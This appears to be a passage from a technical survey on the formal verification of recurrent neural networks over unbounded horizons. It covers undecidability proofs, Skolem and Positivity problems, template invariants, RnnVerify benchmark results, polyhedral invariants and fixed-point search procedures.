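Consider a small machine with one counter in use. From START it adds 1 and goes to P. From P it adds 1 and goes to Q. In Q it subtracts 1 and stays in Q while the counter is above zero, and goes to END when the counter is zero. Each input symbol names an action and the control state that follows it, so the correct run is the sequence

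(P, add), (Q, add), (Q, subtract), (Q, subtract), (END, zero)

and the counter takes the values 1, 2, 1, 0, 0. The sequence (P, add), (Q, add), (END, zero) uses only transitions that the machine has, but it is a false record because the counter is 2 when the zero test takes place.

The model checks such sequences with three layers:

1. The first layer keeps the counters by adding 1, −1 or 0 for each symbol.
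2. The second layer recovers the previous control state and outputs an error of 1 if the transition does not exist, a counter has gone below zero, or a zero test takes place with the counter above zero.
3. The third layer adds up the errors.

At the end of the input, the model accepts if the total error is 0 and the last control state is END. An accepted input sequence exists if and only if the machine halts. If acceptance is the bad event, a complete verifier for these models would decide the halting problem.

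The second layer needs a small trick, since the state at the previous step is not part of the current symbol. For each bit x that it has to remember, it computes

hₜ = hₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ

Subtracting the current bit leaves xₜ₋₁/4 plus contributions from older bits that total at most 1/12. The remainder is therefore at least 1/4 if the previous bit was 1 and at most 1/12 if it was 0, and this gap makes the reading reliable, as it does with the stacks.

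The three layers' states together form one hidden state with one step map, so the result also holds under the general definition of a recurrent network. The matrices in the proof are diagonal and the same at every step, so the result covers both diagonal and time-invariant models. No layer multiplies its old state by more than 1, so limiting that factor does not make a complete verifier possible when inputs keep arriving and a counter can grow without limit. Bournez and colleagues hope that networks which never increase distances are easier to verify, but that hope concerns networks with bounded states and no inputs.

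Counters also need far less precision than stacks. A stack needs two more binary digits for every cell it holds, but a counter is at most n after n steps, so it needs only about log₂ n bits. That is 10 bits for a thousand steps and 20 for a million. The layer that recovers the previous state works with six bits, because it needs only the leading digits and the older ones can be rounded away. Alsmann and Lange conclude that the problem stays undecidable even if the model's precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This result does not extend to precision that stays fixed for all input lengths, because the counters then have a largest value.

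### Language models with ReLU units

Chen and colleagues apply the Turing machine construction to language models. Their networks have a single layer of ReLU units and rational weights. After each symbol, the network assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, including an end-of-string marker. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities the network assigns to each of its symbols and to the end marker.

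A network is consistent if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1, so a network with a positive probability of never stopping is inconsistent. The proof that no algorithm can decide consistency uses a network that simulates a Turing machine while producing a string of a's. As long as the machine runs, the probability of stopping shrinks quickly, from 12% at the first step to under 2% at the next. If the machine never halts, the probabilities of all finite strings add up to less than 15%. If it halts after T steps, a signal makes the score for stopping rise faster than the score for continuing. Stopping becomes more likely than continuing after about 3T steps, and the total is 1. The network is therefore consistent exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine.

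The same network shows that no algorithm can decide whether some string has a probability above a given threshold. Every string has a probability below 0.12 if the machine never halts, while some string has a probability of at least 0.25 if it halts. Chen and colleagues also prove that it is undecidable whether two networks give the same probability to every string, and whether a network with fewer units could replace a given one.

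The threshold question becomes decidable if the network is known to be consistent. Suppose the threshold is 0.3. A program lists the strings one by one and adds up their probabilities until it finds a string with probability above 0.3 or the total passes 0.7, at which point no remaining string can exceed 0.3. The program always stops because the total approaches 1.

This procedure is complete in the strict sense, but nobody can predict how long it will take. Chen and colleagues show that no computable function of a network's size bounds the length of its most probable string. The user also has to know that the network is consistent, which no algorithm can check in general.

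### Integer, rational and real weights

With ReLU units, the trouble arises even when every hidden number is a whole number, so it doesn't depend on fractions with ever more digits. A network can hold a counter c as a hidden number, add to it or subtract from it, and test it with ReLU(1 − c), which is 1 when c = 0 and 0 for every larger whole number. With switches like the one for Turing machine rules, the network can then run a two-counter machine using only integer weights. Its hidden numbers have no upper limit. If the units instead clip every value to the range from 0 to 1, a network with integer weights that starts from zeros and ones and receives no input can only ever contain zeros and ones. It therefore has finitely many states, and a program can check them all.

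Networks with arbitrary real weights can compute functions that no algorithm can. If all Turing machines are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is a real number r whose nth base-4 digit is 3 if machine n halts on an empty tape and 1 if it does not. A network with r as a weight could load r as a stack, pop n − 1 digits and read the next one to decide whether machine n halts.

But nobody could give such a network to a verifier. No program can print the digits of r, because that program would decide the halting problem. A verifier receives its network as a finite file, and there are more real numbers than finite files, so most real numbers have no finite description. Some irrational numbers do have one. For example, the square root of 2 is the positive solution of x² = 2, and a verifier could accept weights in that form. That would only enlarge a class of networks for which verification is already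 undecidable. The weights in an actual model file are floating-point numbers, which are rational, so the rational case is the one that matters for a claim about exact arithmetic.

### What remains possible for particular networks

Undecidability means that no single algorithm can give the correct answer for every network in a class. It does not imply that any particular network is impossible to settle. For example, a few lines of algebra prove that the halving network never reaches 2. For any single network, either a program that just prints "safe" or one that just prints "unsafe" is correct, and the difficulty is finding out which.

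Deciding whether such a network is safe can be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Turing machine can test the even numbers in order and halt at the first exception, and the network built from it is safe exactly if the conjecture is true. A complete verifier would settle the conjecture mechanically, along with every other conjecture that a single checkable counterexample would refute.

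Undecidability for all ReLU networks also does not imply undecidability for every smaller class. Bournez and colleagues note that verification takes polynomial time when each layer has a single unit, and that the case of two units is open. Other restrictions limit the horizon, the precision or the step map. A developer can therefore claim completeness for unlimited sequence lengths without contradiction if the claim names a class that excludes the constructions above.

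The networks in the proofs are built by hand, and a network trained to land a spacecraft may behave much more simply. But a verifier cannot rely on this in a proof just because the network was trained. Chen and colleagues give a two-layer network that is inconsistent and whose weights gradient training would leave unchanged. They chose the weights by hand, so the example shows little about ordinary training runs, but it rules out a general guarantee that training produces consistent networks.

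### Linear recurrences, the borderline case

The Turing machine construction needs ReLU to choose between rules. Without ReLU and without inputs, the step map is linear:

hₜ = W hₜ₋₁

These networks are a special case of ReLU networks, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). Each one starts from a single known state and has only one possible run, but nobody knows whether unbounded safety is decidable for them.

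Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, uₜ = c·hₜ. The outputs then form a linear recurrence sequence, in which each term is a fixed combination of a fixed number of earlier terms. That number is the order of the sequence, and it is at most the number of hidden units. The Fibonacci sequence, where each term is the sum of the two before it, has order 2. Two safety questions about such outputs have names:

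- The Skolem problem is to decide whether some term is exactly 0.
- The Positivity problem is to decide whether every term is at least 0.

For a network, the Skolem problem is whether the state ever lands on a given flat surface through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) describes this question as equivalent to the standard Skolem problem. The Positivity problem is whether the state ever crosses to the wrong side of such a surface.

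*A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the Skolem problem is decidable up to order 4, a limit that dates from the 1980s, and open from order 5. The survey quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who called this "faintly outrageous" because it means that we cannot decide the halting problem even for "linear" automata. The Positivity problem is decidable up to order 5, or up to order 9 for simple sequences, whose characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots. In November 2026, *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* still described the Skolem problem as open.

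An algorithm for Positivity would also solve Skolem. Multiplying the terms by suitable whole numbers turns any rational sequence into a whole-number sequence vₙ with the same zeros. Squaring the terms and subtracting 1 gives another linear recurrence sequence, vₙ² − 1, which is negative exactly where vₙ = 0. So vₙ has no zero exactly when every term of vₙ² − 1 is at least 0. Positivity is probably harder, since Bacik and colleagues explain that solving it at order 6 would require substantial new results on how closely fractions can approximate certain numbers.

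The obstacle in the Skolem problem is again the lack of a known computable bound on how many terms to check. The Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem implies that any linear recurrence sequence splits into finitely many interleaved sequences, each either zero throughout or with only finitely many zeros. A verifier could therefore stop after some finite number of terms, but none of the known proofs shows how to compute that number.

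Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, propose a horizon. Let H be the largest of the order, the sizes of the coefficients and the sizes of the starting terms. For sequences with large enough H that do not need splitting, they expect every zero to occur at a position n with

n < exp(exp(10·H·log H))

If H = 12, this bound has about 10^129 digits, so it would make the problem decidable but not practical to solve. They derive the bound from a conjecture about gaps between certain prime numbers, a stronger form of Cramér's conjecture, which is itself unproved. They also prove, without any conjecture, that the positions at which any sequence could have a zero beyond its bound make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers.

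Another approach is to prove that no term is 0 by finding a whole number m ≥ 2 that divides none of the terms, since every such m divides 0. A program can check any given m because the terms' remainders on division by m eventually repeat. Bacik and colleagues report that a method based on this idea would decide the Skolem problem for all simple sequences if two further conjectures hold. They also show that the plain version fails on the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Its terms are all positive, but every m divides some of them, so a search for a suitable m would run forever. This happens because continuing the sequence one step backwards gives 0, and the remainders repeat in a cycle, so the remainder 0 keeps coming back.

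## Completeness relative to a family of invariants

An inductive invariant proves safety for sequences of every length with a check on a single step, rather than a separate check for each length. Finding an invariant is the hard part, but if the user fixes its form and leaves only some numbers open, an algorithm can often determine whether some choice of those numbers works.

### The search as one formula

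Let S(p) be the set of states that a template describes when its adjustable numbers, or parameters, have the values p. For intervals from 0 to c, p is just the number c. Write F for the step map. The set S(p) proves safety if it meets three conditions:

- Start: every initial state lies in S(p).
- Step: if h lies in S(p) and x is an allowed input, then F(h, x) lies in S(p).
- Safety: no bad state lies in S(p).

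The search for an invariant is then the question whether

there is a p such that, for all h and x, the start, step and safety conditions hold.

This formula does not contain the horizon T. It has finitely many unknowns, which are the parameters, the hidden-state values and the inputs of one step. If polynomial equations and inequalities define the template, the formula uses only addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers. These operations can also express ReLU, because linear conditions describe each of its two modes.

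Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every formula of this kind by quantifier elimination, which replaces a formula containing "for all" or "there is" with an equivalent formula without them. For example, "there is a real number h with h² + bh + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. Eliminating h and x from the search formula leaves a condition on the parameters alone, and eliminating the parameters leaves "true" or "false".

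Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, sets up the search this way for programs in general. The method covers boxes, polyhedra with a bounded number of faces, and templates that contain "or". A ReLU network with rational weights is one such program, so the search is complete relative to any template with finitely many real parameters and polynomial constraints. If the search finds nothing, no invariant of that form exists, but the network may still be safe.

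In *Semialgebraic Invariant Synthesis for the Kannan-Lipton Orbit Problem*, Fijalkow, Ohlmann and colleagues (2017) distinguish "completeness" from "relative completeness". A family of invariants is complete if every safe system has a suitable invariant in the family. It is relatively complete if an algorithm can determine whether a given system has one. A family can be relatively complete even if it contains suitable invariants for few safe systems.

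### Intervals for the halving network

For the halving network and the template [0, c], the start condition is c ≥ 0. The step condition requires h/2 + x ≤ c for every h between 0 and c and every x between 0 and 1. The worst case is h = c and x = 1, which gives

c/2 + 1 ≤ c, or c ≥ 2.

So [0, c] is inductive exactly when c is at least 2. For the threshold 2.1, the safety condition is c < 2.1, so any c with 2 ≤ c < 2.1 works. For example, [0, 2] proves that h never reaches 2.1, however long the sequence.

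For the threshold 2, the safety condition is c < 2, which contradicts c ≥ 2, so no interval [0, c] works. A complete search over this template correctly reports that there is none. Changing the left endpoint doesn't help, because every invariant contains all the reachable states, here the numbers from 0 up to but not including 2, and any closed set that contains them also contains 2. The same argument rules out finite unions of closed intervals.

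The half-open interval [0, 2) does work. If h < 2 and x ≤ 1, then h/2 + x < 2, so no step leaves the interval. The template that succeeds differs from the one that fails only in using "<" instead of "≤".

### What the guarantee costs

The search takes the least computation when the template fixes the directions of all the faces and leaves only their positions open. Such a template, for example a box, has the form Ah ≤ b, where A is a fixed matrix and b contains the parameters. If two sets of this form both meet the start and step conditions, so does their intersection, which has the same form with the smaller of the two bounds in each direction. So if any inductive set of this form exists, there is a smallest one, and if the smallest one contains a bad state, so do all the others. For the halving network, the smallest inductive closed interval is [0, 2].

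*Invariant Generation through Strategy Iteration in Succinctly Represented Control Flow Graphs* (Gawlitza and Monniaux, 2012) gives an algorithm that computes the smallest invariant of this form for programs with piecewise linear steps, which include ReLU step maps. The algorithm uses polynomial memory and at most exponential time. The paper also proves that deciding whether a suitable b exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and contains problems of deciding whether some short certificate, here b, passes every one of a possibly exponential number of tests. Checking the step condition for a given b is itself a feed-forward verification problem, which takes exponential time in the worst case. The hardness result holds even for a template that bounds a single variable from one side, but the proof is for the whole class of piecewise linear programs, not specifically for ReLU networks.

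If the directions of the faces are also parameters, they multiply the hidden-state values and the formula is no longer linear. A box around the states of 32 hidden units has 64 parameters, while a polyhedron with 100 faces has 3,300, since each face needs 32 coefficients and a constant. Quantifier elimination methods used in practice take time that is doubly exponential in the number of variables. *Pegasus* (2020) gives this as the reason its tool for continuous systems relies on faster, incomplete methods. *Template-based Program Synthesis using Stellensätze* (2022) describes a related template problem, filling in missing parts of a program, as decidable but out of reach of general solvers even for three-line programs. The guarantee for general polynomial templates is therefore theoretical for recurrent networks of realistic size.

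### RnnVerify and bounds that grow with time

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz built a tool, RnnVerify, that makes the search practical by using a much narrower template. After k steps, each hidden number h has to satisfy

αk ≤ h ≤ βk

for two coefficients α and β. Both bounds are 0 at the start, when the memory is empty, and then change at a constant rate.

To check the step condition, Jacoby and colleagues turn the recurrent network into a feed-forward "snapshot" network. The stored hidden values become ordinary inputs, and one extra input represents the time step. Marabou, a feed-forward verifier, checks whether any state within the bounds after k steps can lead to a state outside the bounds after k + 1. If none can, another query checks whether a state within the bounds can produce a bad output.

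For example, the running-total network takes inputs between −3 and 3. The bound h ≤ 3k on the total after k steps passes the step check, because adding at most 3 to at most 3k gives at most 3(k + 1). The total is therefore at most 12 before the fifth step and at most 15 after it, which is below the bad value of 16.

With a single memory cell, the tool can find β by binary search. It raises β if the step check fails, and lowers β if the step check passes but the property check fails. The search ends when both checks pass or when the remaining range is narrower than a small tolerance ε.

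When a layer has several cells, their coefficients depend on one another. In an example from Jacoby and colleagues, a coefficient of 8 works for the first cell as long as the second cell's coefficient is 0. But a coefficient of 0 makes the second cell's bound too low, and raising it to 2 makes 8 too small for the first cell. RnnVerify therefore chooses all the coefficients in a layer together, using a mixed-integer linear programme.

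Each RnnVerify query includes a horizon T. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the invariants as a way to remove explicit dependence on the horizon. This is true of the snapshot network's size, which is the same for every T. The property check still needs a limit on the time step, because an upper bound that keeps growing eventually passes any fixed threshold. The mixed-integer programme also has separate constraints for each step up to the horizon.

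The halving network shows how much this matters. The step condition for the upper bound is

βk/2 + 1 ≤ β(k + 1) for every k ≥ 0,

and the case k = 0 requires β ≥ 1. The best bound is therefore h ≤ k. Before step t the state is at most t − 1, so after step t it is at most

(t − 1)/2 + 1 = (t + 1)/2.

This is 2 at step 3 and 2.5 at step 4, so the template can show that the state stays below 2.1 only up to step 3. From step 199 on, it cannot even show that the state stays below 100, although the state never reaches 2. Adding a constant to the template, so that the upper bound is βk + c, would solve the problem on this network, because β = 0 and c = 2 give the interval [0, 2].

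### What RnnVerify proved

Jacoby and colleagues tested the tool on six speaker recognition networks with one or two recurrent layers. For each network they took 25 fixed inputs, repeated each one at every step, and tested every horizon from 2 to 20, for a total of 2,850 queries. Each query asked whether changing every input component by at most 0.01 could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the top-ranked one at the final step.

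RnnVerify proved that this was impossible in 1,919 cases (67%). The other 931 were inconclusive, because either the network was vulnerable or the proof needed a different kind of invariant. The median running time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was about 95 minutes. The table gives the number of proofs for each network.

| Memory cells in recurrent layers | Horizon 2 (of 25) | Horizon 5 (of 25) | Horizon 10 (of 25) | Horizon 20 (of 25) | All horizons (of 475) |
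|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

The two smallest networks account for almost half of the proofs. On the network with eight cells in one layer, the tool proved all 25 cases at horizon 2, five at horizon 3 and only two at each later horizon. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the general decline to the template, whose bounds get looser with every step while the hidden values usually don't grow much. The halving network behaves the same way.

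The advantage over unrolling is speed at long horizons. On a smaller network, RnnVerify answered a query with horizon 180 in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had no answer after 24 hours.

### Is the search complete for its own template?

Jacoby and colleagues say that the mixed-integer solver is guaranteed to return a valid invariant or correctly report that none exists. For a network with one recurrent layer and a separate range for each input, the guarantee holds in exact arithmetic, up to the chosen horizon. The bounds give each hidden value its own range, so a weighted sum is largest when every value with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every value with a negative weight is at the bottom. The condition that must hold for all states therefore reduces to a finite list of constraints on the coefficients, with a 0-or-1 unknown wherever a ReLU requires a choice.

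The intersection argument used for boxes also shows that there is a tightest invariant of this form. It is the only one that minimizes the cost function Jacoby and colleagues suggest, which is the sum of the upper coefficients minus the sum of the lower ones. An exact solver would therefore find this invariant at the first attempt, and if the invariant failed to prove the property, no other of the same form would succeed.

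A verifier can correctly report that the family contains no invariant for a network that is safe. For example, if the halving network's weight of 1/2 is replaced by 3/2, each step updates h to ReLU(3h/2 + x). After three steps h is at most 4.75, so the network is safe for threshold 10 at horizon 3. But no β gives an invariant, because a bound of 2β after two steps allows h to reach 3β + 1 after three, which exceeds the required 3β.

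The tool itself falls short of the exact search in several ways:

- **Tolerance.** On the halving network with horizon 3 and threshold 2.001, only coefficients from 1 up to just under 1.001 prove the property. With ε = 0.01, the binary search may stop without trying any of them.
- **Refinement.** When a proof attempt fails, the tool asks for every bound to be tighter by some small amount. This request can be impossible to meet even if tightening a single bound would be enough. The tool also stops after a set number of attempts.
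- **Fractional time steps.** The snapshot network treats the time step as a real number. Suppose a network counts its steps exactly, so that h = k, and a state between 1.4 and 1.6 is bad. The network is safe, but the property check fails because it also considers "step 1.5".
- **Rounding.** On the network with four cells in one layer, the tool proved 24 of the 25 cases at horizon 6 and all 25 at horizon 7. Jacoby and colleagues traced such reversals to numerical instability in the solvers.

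RnnVerify's core method is complete for one layer and a fixed horizon. The full tool is designed to be sound, but it is incomplete even for its own template, so an inconclusive result does not establish that the template contains no proof.

### A rotation that no polyhedron can contain

A better search cannot help if the family has no suitable member. Consider a network that rotates a point in the plane at every step, using the matrix with rows (3/5, −4/5) and (4/5, 3/5). If the point has coordinates u and v, the new coordinates are

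u′ = 3u/5 − 4v/5,  v′ = 4u/5 + 3v/5.

Hidden ReLU units cannot hold negative numbers, so the network stores each coordinate as a pair, ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u), whose difference is u. Four hidden units in a single layer are enough. The network receives no input and starts at (1, 0), and a state is bad if u ≥ 1.1.

The rotation preserves u² + v², because (3/5)² + (4/5)² = 1. The disc u² + v² ≤ 1 is therefore an invariant, and it contains no bad state. A search over the one-parameter template u² + v² ≤ c finds it immediately.

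The square with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ v ≤ 1 contains every reachable point, but it is not invariant, because its corner (1, 1) moves to (−1/5, 7/5), outside the square. No polygon can serve as the invariant either, however many sides it uses to approximate the disc.

The reason is that the rotation never repeats. Starting from (1, 0), the point after n steps is (a/5ⁿ, b/5ⁿ) for integers a and b. At n = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, and each further step replaces a by 3a − 4b and b by 4a + 3b. So a always has remainder 3 when divided by 5, and b has remainder 4. If the point returned to (1, 0), a would be 5ⁿ, which has remainder 0. The rotation therefore never returns (1, 0) to itself, and every point except the origin moves through infinitely many positions.

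Now suppose that a convex polyhedron in the space of the four hidden numbers is an invariant. The corresponding values of u and v form a convex polygon, possibly unbounded, and the rotation maps this polygon into itself. There are two cases:

- If the polygon is bounded, take a corner as far as possible from the origin. The rotation keeps this corner at the same distance, and a point at the maximum distance has to be a corner. All its infinitely many positions are therefore corners, but a polygon has finitely many.
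- If the polygon is unbounded, it extends forever in some direction. It then also extends forever in every direction that the rotation produces from that one. The first seven of these already surround the origin, so the polygon is the whole plane and contains bad states.

This also holds with strict inequalities, because the same argument applies to the polygon with its edges included. Fijalkow and colleagues state the corresponding result for a rotation with the same numbers 3, 4 and 5, where the only invariant polygons are the empty set, the origin and the whole plane. They add that finite unions of polygons are no more useful for answering any nontrivial question about this rotation.

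Polynomial templates have a similar limit. If (0, 1) is the only bad position, the same network is safe, since a never has remainder 0 and so u is never 0. Yet no set defined by polynomial inequalities proves it. Fijalkow and colleagues show this for a general class of linear systems, and the circle has a short proof. A polynomial that does not vanish on the whole circle vanishes at only finitely many of its points, so the part of the circle outside the invariant consists of finitely many points and arcs. It contains no arc, because the network's positions all lie in the invariant and come arbitrarily close to every point of the circle. So only finitely many points are missing. But if (0, 1) is missing, the point that moves to (0, 1) must also be missing, as must the point before that, and so on, which makes infinitely many missing points, a contradiction.

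Such failures are rare for purely linear step maps with a single bad point. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that they occur only when the matrix behaves like a combination of rotations and the bad point is unreachable but lies in the closure of the reachable states. They also give an algorithm that uses polynomial memory to decide whether a polynomial invariant exists, and constructs one if it does.

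### Polyhedra with any number of faces

Limiting the number of faces keeps the search decidable, as *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (Monniaux, 2017) showed for programs with real variables. A user might prefer to ask whether any convex polyhedron works, however many faces it has, but that question is no longer a single formula over the reals because the number of parameters has no limit.

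Monniaux suspected that the question was undecidable but could at first prove it only for programs that may contain a quadratic test. In 2022 Monniaux reported that attempts to do without the quadratic test had failed. The proof came in September 2026. Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, shows that no algorithm can decide whether suitable polyhedra exist, even if all of these conditions hold:

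- The program has six numerical variables, all integers or all rationals, and finitely many control locations.
- All tests and updates are linear, and all tests use non-strict inequalities.
- The program is deterministic.
- The invariant consists of one convex polyhedron for each control location, and it has to prove that the program never reaches a given location.

The result also holds if the polyhedra must be bounded.

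The proof converts a counter machine into a program that is always safe, but whether it can be proved safe using polyhedra depends on whether the machine halts. The program counts its steps in a variable t and keeps another variable y equal to t(t + 1)/2, so (t, y) moves along a parabola through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) and so on.

If the machine runs forever, some polyhedron must contain infinitely many of these points. It therefore contains a straight ray along which t grows without limit. The parabola grows faster than any straight line, so the ray eventually falls below it. The program is built so that any state below the parabola leads to the bad location. Therefore, no polyhedron can serve as the required invariant.

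If the machine halts, the program visits only finitely many points on the parabola, and bounded polyhedra can contain them. But a convex polyhedron also contains all the points between them, and some of these might lead to a bad state. The 2017 proof blocked these points with the quadratic test y = t(t + 1)/2. Monniaux now uses linear steps instead. After each machine step, the program copies (t, y) and repeatedly lowers y by t and t by 1 until t is 0. If the original point is on the parabola, the copy always ends at (0, 0). The point halfway between (1, 1) and (3, 6) is (2, 3.5), and its copy goes to (1, 1.5) and then (0, 0.5). The program can't continue from this point because the machine's next step is possible only when the copy ends at (0, 0).

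The existence of suitable polyhedra is still semi-decidable, because a program can list all polyhedra with rational coefficients and check each one. Decidability is open for two to five variables. With one variable, the polyhedra are intervals and the problem is decidable.

Monniaux's theorem does not directly cover ReLU networks, because a ReLU step map is continuous. The programs in the theorem have separate control locations and tests such as "t = 0", so a tiny change in the state can change which step comes next.

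Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues had already settled the question for finite unions of polyhedra in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (2019). It is undecidable even for systems that have no tests and apply either of two fixed matrices at each step. It is decidable if there is only one matrix and one bad point, and the sets are closed. That case includes networks with purely linear units and no inputs.

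| Form of the invariant | Kind of step | Can an algorithm decide whether one exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Polyhedra with fixed face directions | Piecewise linear | Yes, Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Polyhedra with at most r faces | Linear updates, polynomial tests, real variables | Yes |
| Polyhedra with any number of faces | Linear updates and tests, six variables | No |
| Finite unions of polyhedra | Either of two matrices | No |
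| Closed finite unions of polyhedra | One matrix, one bad point | Yes |
| Sets defined by polynomial inequalities | One matrix, one bad point | Yes |

Tools that look for general polyhedra have to rely on heuristics. In *Verification of recurrent neural networks for cognitive tasks via reachability analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) combine invariant detection with tracking polytopes (bounded polyhedra) from step to step.

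### Safe networks without a checkable invariant

Every safe network has an invariant, the set of all its reachable states. That set is often no help, because checking that it contains no bad state is the original problem. A useful family of invariants has to be checkable, meaning that a program can list all its members and can confirm in finite time whenever a member meets the start, step and safety conditions for a given network. Polyhedra and sets defined by polynomial inequalities are both checkable when their coefficients are rational.

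No checkable family contains a suitable invariant for every safe ReLU network with rational weights. If one did, a program could confirm that any safe network is safe by searching the family and giving each candidate a growing amount of checking time. Running this search alongside unrolling would then decide unbounded safety for every such network, which the undecidability of the halting problem rules out.

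So every checkable family lacks a suitable invariant for some safe network. Combining several families doesn't avoid this, since the combination is also a checkable family. The same limit holds if each candidate comes with a written proof, provided that a program can check the proofs and they never establish anything false.

A network that can't be verified with one family of invariants may be easy to verify with another. For example, the rotation that has to avoid (0, 1) has no polynomial invariant, but it has one defined by remainders on division by 5. This invariant consists of the starting point and all points (a/5ⁿ, b/5ⁿ) with n ≥ 1 in which a has remainder 3 and b has remainder 4. A richer family can verify more networks, but still not all the safe ones.

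Blass and Gurevich's *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* illustrates this limit with an ordinary program that has one loop and three whole-number variables and never stops. Proving that it never stops requires an invariant that contains every state reachable from the start and no state from which the program would stop. For this program, no algorithm can separate these two kinds of state, so every such invariant is undecidable. This means that no algorithm can determine, for every state, whether the invariant contains it.

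The program simulates a Turing machine, so the stack construction turns it into a single ReLU network. The network is safe when the bad states are the halting states. If an algorithm could decide which rational states belong to an invariant that proves safety, it could separate the two kinds of machine configuration, which is impossible. This one network therefore has no such invariant defined by linear or polynomial inequalities with rational coefficients, whatever their number or degree.

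## Repeated states and fixed points: procedures that may answer unknown

A verifier can also build candidate invariants without a template, using the states that the network reaches. Hosseini and colleagues do this in their 2025 framework for verifying properties over unlimited time. The framework covers "always" properties, which require every run to stay safe at every step, and "eventually" properties, which require every run to reach a goal state at some step. They prove that verification is undecidable for their systems in general, so their procedures search only to a depth k that the user chooses, and may return "unknown".

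### Three procedures

The simplest procedure checks finite paths. One run that reaches a bad state within k steps refutes an "always" property. If every run reaches the goal within k steps, the "eventually" property is true. For example, with all inputs held at 1, the halving network's state h reaches 1.9375 at step 5, so h eventually exceeds 1.9. Finite paths cannot refute an "eventually" property, because a run that has missed the goal for k steps may still reach it later.

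Lasso search fills that gap by looking for a run that avoids the goal and returns to a state it has already visited. Such a run is called a lasso because it has a stem leading into a loop. Repeating the loop's inputs takes the run around the loop again, so it can avoid the goal forever. The whole state has to match, including the environment's variables and every value in the network's hidden state, or the same inputs might lead somewhere else.

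The last procedure searches for an inductive invariant in two ways at once. It grows one set from the initial states by adding the states the network can reach at each further step. If a step adds nothing new, the set has reached a fixed point and is the smallest inductive invariant. The procedure also shrinks a second set, which starts as all possible states, by repeatedly applying the step map to the whole set. After t rounds, the second set contains every state that a run can occupy from step t onwards. If it contains no bad state and the steps before t are also safe, the network is always safe.

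Hosseini and colleagues tabulate which answers each procedure can give:

| Procedure | "Always" property | "Eventually" property |
|---|---|---|
| Finite paths | Can refute it | Can prove it |
| Lasso search | No use | Can refute it |
| Growing and shrinking sets | Can prove it | Can refute it, by proving that no run ever reaches the goal |

A proof at some depth k, a lasso or an invariant can settle the question in some cases but not all. Suppose h starts strictly between 0 and 1 and doubles at every step, and the property is that every run eventually reaches at least 1. The property is true, so no lasso or invariant can correctly refute it. But starting values near 0 need arbitrarily many steps, so no depth k is enough to prove it.

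The printed version of the set procedure also has a small gap. It checks the states after each step but not the initial states. It would therefore pass a network that starts in a bad state, moves to a good one and stays there. Checking the initial states as well fixes this.

### What happens on the halving network

With every input held at 1, the halving network runs through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on without repeating a state. The claim that h eventually reaches 2 is false, but no lasso exists to refute it. The growing set never stabilizes either, since every step adds a new state. If the inputs may vary between 0 and 1, the set is an interval whose upper end also rises at every step. Without a depth limit, the growing search would run forever.

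The shrinking set does better on one of the two thresholds. Suppose the user declares that h always lies between 0 and 10. Each round replaces the upper end u by u/2 + 1, which gives

10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125, 2.0625, …

After seven rounds the upper end is below 2.1, and the earlier steps are safe, so the procedure proves that h never reaches 2.1. It never succeeds for the threshold 2, because the upper end after t rounds is 2 + 8/2^t, always more than 2. If the user declares no upper limit for h, the set starts as all numbers from 0 up and never shrinks, so the procedure cannot prove even the 2.1 bound.

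A verifier can stop the set from growing by overestimating it. Zhang and colleagues considered this in 2020 for ReLU networks. Their method takes a polytope, computes where one step sends it, and joins the two into a larger polytope, repeating this until the result contains its own image or includes an unsafe state. They note that the tightest join, the convex hull, may never reach a fixed point. Widening, a standard operation, guarantees that the process ends, but it can discard a constraint each time. On the halving network, discarding the growing upper bound leaves the set of all h ≥ 0, which proves nothing. Zhang and colleagues compromise by keeping the existing faces and moving them outwards just far enough to contain both polytopes. On the halving network, their join would produce the same endless sequence of upper bounds, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on.

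Searching for invariants can help on suitable networks. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with seven hidden units, trained to judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, over 110 steps. With a limit of 100 minutes per case, tracking polytopes settled 23 of 30 cases, and adding the search for invariants raised that to 27. The task has a fixed length, so the invariants here saved work on a finite calculation. In the remaining three cases, the polytopes had about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. SPACER, a general-purpose model checker, could solve variants of the same problem but took over 20 hours, mainly because it uses exact arithmetic, which is slow.

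Testing for a fixed point takes a lot of computation. The verifier has to establish that for every state reachable at step t there is a shorter run that leads to the same state. Bollig's result on linear real arithmetic implies that this combination of "for all" and "there is" is decidable for ReLU networks. Deciding it is still harder than using a solver to search for a single bad run. Zhang and colleagues need both the faces and the corners of their polytopes for the test, and converting between them becomes slow as the number of faces grows.

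### When two sets overlap but no run repeats

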